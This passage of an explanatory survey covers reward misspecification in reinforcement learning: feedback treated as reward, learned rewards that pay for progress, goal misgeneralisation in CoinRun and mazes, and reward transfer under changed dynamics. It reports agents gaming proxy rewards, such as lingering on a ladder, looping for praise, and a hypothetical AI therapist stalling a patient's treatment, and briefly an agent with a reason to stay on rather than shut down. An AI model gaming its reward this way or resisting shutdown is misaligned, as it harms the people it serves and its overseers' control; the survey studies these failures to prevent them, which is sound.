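Here fᵢ is the feedback for action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and P(π) is the policy's probability before any feedback. Suppose a dog initially considers two policies, "keep to the path" and "cut through the garden", equally likely to be correct. If a teacher praises a correct step 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent of the time, one word of praise on the path raises the probability of "keep to the path" to 90 percent, and a second raises it to almost 99 percent. Further praise barely changes the probability, so the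 dog has no reason to go back for more. If the dog instead treated praise as a reward, it would gain as much from the tenth word as from the first.

Ho and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden, to find out which learner people have in mind. A dog could follow the path for three steps, then cut back through the garden to where it started, making a lap of six moves. A teacher who marks each move as right or wrong will praise four of them and scold two. If each praise is worth 0.5 and each scolding −0.5, the dog gains 1 per lap and can repeat the lap forever, whereas reaching the house ends the praise.

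In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Their responses to the six moves of the loop summed to +1.20 on average, and the sum was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Yet 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing, so they did not seem to assume that dogs ignore later rewards.

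These people never saw a dog go round the loop, so they may not have noticed the loop. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. Its moves followed a script in which it gradually improved, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, and went round the loop on the eighth. The average total for the loop fell to +0.67, and 24 people still gave a positive total. Praise for correct steps also declined over the days but stayed above zero, which suggests that some people were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

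The message theory does not explain all of this feedback. In the first experiment, 17 of the 39 people gave feedback that fitted the theory closely, but another 17 mostly praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A dog could earn praise from them by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises its total reward. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that adding up such feedback is unsafe than that people always mean it as a message.

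In the 2019 article, Ho and colleagues also had people teach learning programs that responded to their feedback. Some programs treated the feedback as reward and others treated it as a message. People remained strongly inclined to use feedback as communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people similarly expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one.

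### Advantage mistaken for reward

Instead of pressing keys to give feedback, people can compare two short stretches of behaviour and choose the better one. The usual method assumes that they choose the one with the higher total reward, and fits a reward function to their choices. Knox and colleagues argue that people more often choose the stretch that gives up less reward compared with acting optimally, in which case their choices reflect advantages.

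Suppose every move costs 1 point until the robot reaches its goal. One robot takes two steps straight towards the goal, and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a total of −2, so the usual method predicts an even split between them. But the second robot needs two more moves just to get back, which puts it four points behind an optimal robot. Knox and colleagues' model of people's choices is

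P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A₁ − A₂))

where A₁ and A₂ are the sums of the advantages in each stretch. Here they are 0 and −4, so the model predicts that people will choose the direct robot about 98 percent of the time.

If people choose in this way, a program meant to learn their reward function will learn an approximation of the advantage instead. The simplest way to use the learned function is myopic, taking the action with the highest value at each step. But a designer who mistakes it for a reward will train a far-sighted learner to maximise its sum over time.

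Reading approval as reward is harmless when the approval equals the exact advantage, because the same policies are then best for myopic and far-sighted learners. No action has a positive advantage, so no loop of actions can add up to a positive reward.

A learned approximation has errors, and a constant added to the value of every action is hard to avoid because people's choices give no evidence of it. If the program adds 1 to every action's value, both sums in a comparison of equally long stretches rise by the same amount, so their difference does not change. In the corridor, moving right would then earn 1, and waiting in cell 4, which has an advantage of −0.73, would earn 0.27. A myopic robot would still walk straight to the goal, but a robot that added up its rewards without discounting could wait in cell 4 forever, and its total would grow without limit.

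An error in the other direction makes every action seem penalized, so the robot tries to end its run as soon as it can. This does no harm in the corridor, but it could send the robot into the pit in the maze.

The same error can happen with button presses. A trainer who gives +1 for a correct move and −1 for a wrong one ranks the actions much as the advantage does, but correct moves get 1 instead of 0. The extra point doesn't affect TAMER, which only compares the actions in one state. But if rewards are added up over time, the extra points can make the total for a loop positive, so the agent gains by repeating it.

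Knox and colleagues tested the effect of learning errors in small grid worlds, using computer-generated choices based on their own model. In 1,080 runs, they compared a myopic learner with a far-sighted one that maximised the sum of the same learned function. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest total for any loop correctly predicted which learner would do better. The far-sighted learner tended never to finish if this total was positive, and tended to finish even when it should have kept going if the total was negative. In the other two runs, both learners were close to optimal.

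When Knox and colleagues shifted the learned values so that the best action in every state had a value of 0, the two learners performed equally well in all 90 grid worlds tested. The researchers advise against this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if people's choices do depend on total reward.

A safer correction is to include stretches that continue past the end of a run, where every step earns 0 by definition. These give the program a fixed reference point. In 30 grid worlds, including them moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Without them, the far-sighted learner performed poorly.

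Treating advantage as reward can also speed up learning. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward, because the advantage of each step already reflected its long-term effects. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is "not ruinous" on average, but often gives the learner an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a run. Their own model generated the choices, so the experiments show what would happen if people chose this way but don't measure how often they do.

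Language models trained on people's preferences usually avoid the problem because training treats each reply as a separate task with a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, since a conversation has many turns. If the function is an advantage, the discount factor makes no difference to the best policy, and choosing the highest-rated reply is the right way to use the function.

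The learner's horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts rewards, must match what the trainer's signal means. If the trainer judges an action by everything it will lead to, the rating already accounts for the future, so the learner should choose the best-rated action and not add up later ratings. If the trainer rewards only reaching the goal, the learner has to take future rewards into account itself. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which kind of signal a learner has received, since a trainer may press the same key for a good move and for reaching the goal.

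## Learned rewards that pay for progress

People who compare two clips of a robot may prefer one because of what the robot achieved in it, or because the robot ended up closer to finishing its task. The usual method of learning a reward function from these preferences assumes the first reason. If people actually choose for the second reason, the method can learn to reward the robot for being near its goal, and a far-sighted robot may then earn more reward by staying near the goal than by reaching it.

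### Atari games without the score

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games with the score blacked out. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips from the agent's own play, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and chose the better clip in each pair. In the feedback schedule with the most comparisons, out of four, the annotator made 6,800, including 500 before the main training began.

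A neural network called the *reward model* learned from these comparisons to give each moment of play a reward, r̂. It relied on the usual assumption that the chance of an annotator preferring a clip depends on how far its total reward exceeds the other's. If the annotator chooses the first clip, training raises the rewards for what appears in it and lowers those for what appears in the other. The agent maximised the return from r̂ with a discount factor of 0.99, so it was far-sighted.

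In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that selected the clip with the higher game score. In the others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared the clips.

The method worked well in most games when the annotator kept comparing new clips during training. Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the old ones, even though a fully trained reward model should have made the games easier to learn. During training, the reward they earned from the model rose while their game scores collapsed, because the model rewarded the wrong behavior.

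### Stuck on a ladder

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must first fetch a key. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* describes part of the route, which crosses the floor of the room, passes a skull and goes up a ladder to the key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reports that the agent trained on the frozen reward model climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The model rewarded the agent for being there, so it could collect reward on every step without ever taking the key.

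The agents in the other two games also collected reward for near misses. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and when it did jump, it sometimes missed him. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, describes the agent in Hero as earning reward for shots that barely missed a spider.

Marklund and colleagues use the ladder to illustrate what happens when people's choices reflect rewards they expect later. However, the comparisons used to train this reward model probably came from a program rather than from people, and the program compares scores without predicting later rewards. Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best of several runs, but had only one run per game with human annotators.

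A more likely cause is that each comparison covers a whole clip and does not identify which moment earned the points. A clip that shows the agent taking the key usually also shows the agent at the top of the ladder, so a model that rewards being at the top will predict many of the choices correctly. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards generally matched the game's rewards better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit the poor timing in some games.

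The contractors' choices are better evidence about people. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless movements. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

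### How value turns into reward

Suppose two clips start with the agent halfway up the ladder. In one it climbs to the top, and in the other it climbs down. The agent earns no points in either clip, but a person who wants it to get the key will probably choose the first. The usual method can fit this choice only by giving the top of the ladder a higher reward than the bottom.

Marklund and colleagues work out how far this error goes. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards received in it plus the *value* of its final state, meaning the reward they expect from there on. Take two clips that each make one move from the same state s₀, one to s and the other to s′. The reward in s₀ counts equally towards both, so the choice depends only on V(s) − V(s′). The usual method sees the same choices and explains them by r̂(s) − r̂(s′). With unlimited data it therefore learns

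r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′)

If comparisons like this link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

Potential-based shaping also adds a state's value to the reward, but it subtracts that value on the next step, whether the agent leaves or stays. The learned reward does not subtract it, so the agent receives the value on every step it spends in the state.

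### Three states

Marklund and colleagues work out how much value the reward can contain before it does harm in an environment with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The first state gives a reward of 0. Moving from it succeeds only with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. The middle state gives −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and always sends the agent back to the first state. The agent aims to maximize the average reward per step, without discounting.

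Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the first state, one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest possible average.

Now suppose a proxy reward is correct except that it gives 1 in the middle state instead of −1:

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
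|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the first state | 0 | 0 |

Staying in the middle state is by far the best policy under the proxy reward, but it gets the lowest possible true reward, and the agent would do better never to leave the first state. Even a proxy reward of 0.2 in the middle state would make the agent stay there.

This depends on the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in the middle state values staying there at 10 and going on to the goal at about 20, so it goes on. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values staying at 100 and going on at about 41, so it stays.

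Marklund and colleagues describe the fault in the proxy by its *degree of conflation*, β. Apart from its scale and an added constant, a proxy with degree β equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

where r is the true reward and V\* is each state's value under the best policy. Because the task never ends, V\* counts only how far future rewards exceed the best average. If the first state has a value of 0, the middle has 18.6 and the goal 19.8. The middle state is worth almost as much as the goal because the goal is one certain move away.

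A proxy with a β of 0.1 therefore gives the middle state 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96, nearly the same as in the table. Staying becomes the best policy under the proxy once β exceeds about 0.06. For large M and small ε, this threshold is close to ε + 1/M, so it shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to return to.

Their first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1.

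Another theorem covers a proxy learned from the one-move comparisons described above, by people whose values are exactly V\*. Its β is 1, and maximising it leads to the same result whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With an ε of 0.01, the usual method fails once M exceeds about 1.01. The agent loses a point in the middle state on each visit to the goal, so the goal is worth pursuing only if M exceeds 1. In this example, the usual method therefore fails in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing.

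### When progress is easier to repeat than success

Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to an environment where states with high reward are hard to visit often and some state with high value but low reward is easy to occupy.

Changing either property in the example removes the harm. If the agent could always leave the first state at once, it would reach the goal on every third step and earn an average proxy reward of 7 a step, compared with 1 for staying in the middle state. If it could not stay in the middle state, it would collect the misplaced reward only on its way to the goal. Montezuma's Revenge has both properties, since the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely but cannot keep taking the key.

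The theorems do not prove that every larger environment with these properties will produce the same failure. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work and expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. A larger environment may also offer the agent better ways to earn the proxy reward, some of them harmless. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so the two properties give a reason to check for the failure but can't be used to predict how severe it will be.

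One example in the paper is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and resists the compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer. Suppose a reward model learns from choices between transcripts of professional sessions to reward the short periods of resistance. Because the reward ends when a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist could get the most reward by having the patient repeatedly resist for a minute and never build up to the longer periods that treatment requires.

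Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-intentioned provider would notice this and correct it, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step. They also imagine a person who wants an agent to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

### Correcting the reward during training

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it. If the annotator is still comparing clips when an agent starts to linger on the ladder, clips of the lingering soon appear in the comparisons. The annotator prefers clips in which the agent takes the key, so the reward for the top rung falls.

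Continued feedback can correct a model that predicts the annotator's preferences wrongly, but if the annotator keeps rewarding progress for its own sake, more feedback will repeat that mistake. The contractors also kept comparing clips throughout training, with new batches about every six hours, and their preferences still produced reward pits.

### Learning goals and beliefs separately

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, proposes changing the model of how people choose. The program learns two functions from the comparisons, a reward r and a value V, and scores each clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

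r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

where s_T is the clip's last state. It then trains the agent on r alone. A preference for clips that end at the top of the ladder can now raise V there without raising r.

The data can separate the two functions because a state's reward counts on every step the agent spends there, while its value counts only if the clip ends there. Suppose the agent stands on the top rung throughout one clip and reaches it only at the end of another. Both clips end in the same state, so V cancels when they are compared. If people show no preference between the clips, the reward for standing on the rung must be no higher than the reward for climbing towards it. A reward model that gives a high reward for being on the top rung would wrongly predict a strong preference for the first clip.

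The method does not need people's beliefs to be correct. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. So the person prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. The program can explain this preference by assigning a high V to the left edge, without placing any reward there. A program that interpreted the preference as reflecting advantage, and knew the true layout, would infer that the person wanted the robot to move left for its own sake.

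Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two assumptions. First, some reward function expresses what the person wants over an unlimited future. Second, the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using a single picture of the agent and its world. This picture may be false, but it must be consistent, and the starting point must not affect long-run averages in it. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and V fits all the person's preferences, and in every pair that fits, r ranks the possible futures correctly. The person's beliefs can shift r only by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking when the task never ends.

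Their only test used simulated people. Two of them wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares and stay there, but one believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring its typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the true rewards were 0 and 1. That is more than twice as many comparisons as Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game.

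Those comparisons excluded pairs of clips that ended on the same square, and excluding them made the task harder. Larger differences in value between squares slowed learning further. Learning was faster when both clips in every pair ended on the same square, because the values then cancelled out.

The simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed, so the test does not show that real people choose this way. The method also works if people consider only the rewards in the clips, because V can then be zero everywhere. But if people judge clips by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, the method can learn the wrong goals, as the older methods do.

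Small errors could matter too. If the rewards in the three-state example are rescaled from between −1 and 20 to between 0 and 1, an error of about 0.06 in the middle state is enough to make staying there look best. An error of 0.1, the level reached in the grid after 15,000 comparisons, would be more than enough.

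## Trained agents in changed environments

A controller that does well where it trained may have learned the goal, or only a way of reaching it that happens to work there. Often nobody can tell which until the environment changes. The designer could then carry over the trained controller, the rule for giving immediate rewards, or the reward for reaching the goal.

### A barrier on a ring

A robot moves around a ring of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9 clockwise. It starts in cell 0, and its goal is cell 3, which is three moves away clockwise or seven anticlockwise. The trainer gives 1 point for each move clockwise, 0 for staying put and −1 for each move anticlockwise. This rule ranks the actions correctly in every cell on the robot's route. A myopic learner trained on it moves clockwise everywhere and reaches the goal in three moves.

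Somebody then puts a barrier between cells 1 and 2. With a reward of 10 for arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot faces these choices in cell 0:

| Action | Immediate reward | Q\* in the open ring | Q\* with the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | +1 | 8.10 | 4.30 |
| Stay | 0 | 7.29 | 4.78 |
| Anticlockwise | −1 | 6.56 | 5.31 |

The barrier reverses the ranking of the actions but leaves the immediate rewards unchanged. The trained controller walks to cell 1 and pushes against the barrier. More training on the clockwise rule would not help, because pushing earns 0 and turning back earns −1. A far-sighted learner would stop there too, since every move on the long way round earns −1.

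The arrival reward is still correct, so a robot that keeps learning from it can recover. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning and starts with the right estimates for the open ring, including 9 for moving clockwise from cell 1. Its first push against the barrier brings no reward and leaves it in cell 1, so that estimate falls to 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. Further failures lower the estimates near the barrier until the other direction has a higher estimate, and the robot finds the seven-move route.

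Other changes give other results. Suppose somebody wires the motor backwards, so that the command for clockwise drives the robot anticlockwise, or moves the goal to cell 7:

| Change | Keep the controller | Relearn from the clockwise reward | Relearn from the arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier between cells 1 and 2 | Never arrives | Never arrives | 7 moves |
| Motor wired backwards | 7 moves | 3 moves | 3 moves |
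| Goal moved to cell 7 | 7 moves | 7 moves | 3 moves |

The clockwise reward still works with the miswired motor because it depends on how the robot moves, not on the command it sends. The Khepera's gripping module could relearn with larger objects for a similar reason. The arrival reward works in all three cases if the trainer attached it to the goal rather than to cell 3, but the robot has to find the goal again before it can learn from the reward.

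### The coin at the end of the level

A controller can also fail after its environment changes even though its reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

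The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so its success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it ran past the coin and then jumped up and down at the end without stopping.

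Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. An agent that forgot how to jump would also score badly, but that would be a loss of skill rather than goal misgeneralisation.

The same failure occurred in mazes. A simulated mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position. It was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where the red line was in its way. This is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not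 if the designer wanted it to seek yellow objects, and the training reward was the same for both. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in simpler mazes of 5 by 5 cells.

A fourth environment had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

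### Two goals with the same training score

In every CoinRun training level, an agent that reached the coin also reached the right end. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end instead would have produced exactly the same rewards in every run, so the agent had no evidence about which goal the designer meant. It learned whichever goal was easier for its network and algorithm to learn, and running right is simpler than recognising a coin and steering towards it.

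More training on the same levels could not have helped the CoinRun agents, and neither could a better reward, since the reward was already correct. The bicycle that rode in circles and the boat in the lagoon earned plenty of reward for the wrong behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agents earned little in the test levels under the same reward they were trained on.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than the right end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agents walked through it all 114 times they reached it. Each agent also contained a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been, and showed no discernible change when a coin was visible. So the two parts of the agent had learned different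 substitutes for the coin. A designer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### How many levels have to differ

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the two goals require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin far more reliably when it was placed at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, and a higher percentage helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level and found that the agent could then collect coins anywhere. The mouse was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner and gradually enlarged it. Performance improved, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

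In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few such levels may not be enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses no return on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return, it can therefore stop at this policy whenever α is no larger than ε.

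The theorem proves only that this can happen. In CoinRun with 2 percent of the coins moved, an agent that ignored the moved coins would still pick up more than half of them by accident, so it would lose less than 1 percent of its training score. That loss was evidently enough to change what the agent learned. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary training needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels in two environments, a maze with cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests, but only about 1 percent in a third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. A designer therefore cannot assume that a percentage that is safe for one task is safe for another.

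Their remedy is to seek out the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the average return and the maximum is over all policies π′. Instead of the highest average return, training now aims for the smallest worst-case regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and has a regret of 0 everywhere. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε in any level, however rare the level was in training.

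In practice, a program estimates the regret of many levels and trains the agent on the levels with the highest estimates. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels. The most advanced version, which also edited levels to create similar ones and calculated regret exactly, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

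Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can already solve the level. Without one, the researchers used the agent's best score so far in each level as an estimate of the best possible score. This estimate failed with keys and chests, because an agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a level with few chests. The estimated regret in those levels was therefore too low, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is still correct in the rare levels and that training can include them. If training has no distinguishing levels, the method works only if the edits can create some.

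### Relearning from a recovered reward

When an environment changes, a designer can keep the reward and train a new controller, instead of preparing one controller for every change. If nobody has written the reward down, the designer may have to infer it from an expert's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested whether a reward inferred this way still works after a change in the environment's *dynamics*, the way actions lead from one state to the next.

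The AIRL method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from a learner's. It rewards the learner for moves that resemble the expert's, and the classifier and learner improve in turn until the classifier can no longer distinguish the learner's moves from the expert's. The researchers then used the recovered reward to train a new controller in a changed environment.

In one task, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. During training it had to go round a wall on the left, and in the test the opening was on the right. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs:

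| Carried into the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| A controller that imitates the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| A recovered reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| A recovered reward for states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The imitating controller and a new controller trained on the reward for states and actions both headed down the path that was now blocked. With the reward for states only, the point reached the target almost as efficiently as with the true reward. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. Fu and colleagues report that its score was only about 41 percent of the score with the true reward. Another group, in *f-IRL* (2020), used Fu and colleagues' code for the disabled ant and could not match their AIRL results.

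Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with actions included and 891.9 without them.

### Why advantages do not transfer

When AIRL can use both states and actions, it recovers the expert's advantage as the reward. An exact advantage is an ideal reward in the original environment, for both myopic and far-sighted learners. But it is calculated from what each action led to in that environment, so it may no longer be a good reward if actions lead to different outcomes in a new one.

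In the open ring, moving clockwise from cell 1 has an advantage of 0, the highest possible. Suppose the barrier goes up and the trainer keeps using the table of advantages as the reward. Pushing against the barrier is still the action "clockwise" in cell 1, so it still earns 0, and the robot can push forever without penalty. The seven-move route has a return of −2.79 because the table penalises its first two moves, so even a far-sighted learner will now stay at the barrier.

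The problem is caused by looking up the reward by action. The same advantages can be calculated from the cell the robot actually reaches, using V\* from the open ring as the potential. With this calculation, a push that leaves the robot in place earns 0.9 × 9 − 9, or −0.9. From cell 0, walking to the barrier and pushing forever has a return of −8.1, so the detour is better. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers any dynamics, but only if the trainer calculates the shaping reward from the states that actually follow.

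Fu and colleagues therefore split the recovered reward into two parts,

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where h can absorb the shaping and g is the part to carry over. They proved that a recovered reward works under all dynamics if four assumptions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The recovered reward also depends only on the current state.
- The recovered reward leads to exactly the same optimal behaviour as the true one in the original environment.
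- The original dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof supposes that the recovered and true rewards lead to the same behaviour, so they can differ only by γE[f(s′)] − f(s), where f is now some function of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so this difference cannot either, and all the states that can follow s must have the same value of f. The links between states extend this to every state, so f is constant and the recovered reward equals the true one plus a constant. That constant does not change the behaviour as long as the task never ends. To prove that AIRL finds this reward, Fu and colleagues also assume that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that training reaches its exact optimum.

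In the ring, a robot that may stay put can go from cell 0 to cells 9, 0 or 1, and overlapping groups like this link all the cells. If the robot has to move, each cell leads only to its two neighbours, which are both odd or both even, so the odd cells are never linked to the even ones. A recovered reward could then include extra reward for every even cell without affecting a robot that must alternate between odd and even cells, but it could make the robot behave wrongly once it is allowed to stand still.

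A second theorem in the paper states the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Taken literally, this conflicts with Ng and colleagues' result, since potential-based shaping also depends on the next state. The example in the proof supports a narrower claim. In it, action a leads to a good state and action b to a bad one, and the recovered reward gives +1 for a and −1 for b. If the two actions swap their effects, a learner trained on that reward repeatedly goes to the bad state.

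However, it is not enough for a reward to depend only on the state. The proxy reward in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example depended only on the state, yet it kept the agent one step short of its goal. It violated the third assumption because it led to the wrong behaviour even before anything changed.

### Demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics

Without such restrictions on the reward, behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine what will work in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of models of how behaviour depends on reward. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1, so an expert would behave identically under them. If the action later always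 leads to B, it earns 1 under the first function and 0 under the second.

Watching the expert under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. In the open ring, an expert who walks clockwise to cell 3 might want to reach the goal or might just like going clockwise. An expert who goes the long way round when there is a barrier evidently wants to reach the goal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough for the recovered reward to work under any other dynamics. It also gives a condition under which demonstrations from one set are enough, but only for small changes in the dynamics.

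Because demonstrations are hard to obtain, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next one. After seeing the expert in each available environment in turn, the learner picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for behaviour. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than those they compared it with. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert performs worse than that, an extra error remains, proportional to the shortfall.

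### What has to hold after a change

After the environment changes, a trainer can keep giving the same immediate rewards only if they still rank the actions correctly, at least in the states the agent will now visit. Otherwise the trainer has to notice the change and recompute the rewards, as in the corridor with a wall across it.

When a trained agent's environment changes, correct rewards help only if the agent is still learning. An agent that has stopped learning must already have learned the right goal. It can be relied on to have done so only if its training included enough situations where pursuing that goal earned different rewards from pursuing the other goals it might have learned.

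Continued learning may not remove an old goal, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal throughout, and the other 96 on one goal and then a second. Every agent then chose between two objects, across 276 pairs and 100 mazes for each pair.

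The agents had largely consistent preferences, which their latest goal did not fully explain. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. On pairs they had not used to set the scores, the prediction was right 89.73 percent of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so neither result reliably predicts what another agent will prefer.

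After training on a second goal, the agents still placed some value on features of the first, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned much less about the new features. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would tend to value crosses and place almost no value on black. It could do well in its second environment and still choose a red cross over a black ring in a third.

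## Step-by-step rewards for mathematical reasoning

The goal in solving a mathematics problem is the right answer, and each step of a written solution moves closer to it or further away. People who train language models on mathematics can give an *outcome reward*, which scores only the final answer, or a *process reward*, which scores every step.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this training in the same terms as the training of a robot. The state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far. An action adds the next token (a word or part of a word), though many researchers count a whole line as one action. The controller is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The result of an action is never random, because the next state is always the old text plus the new step.

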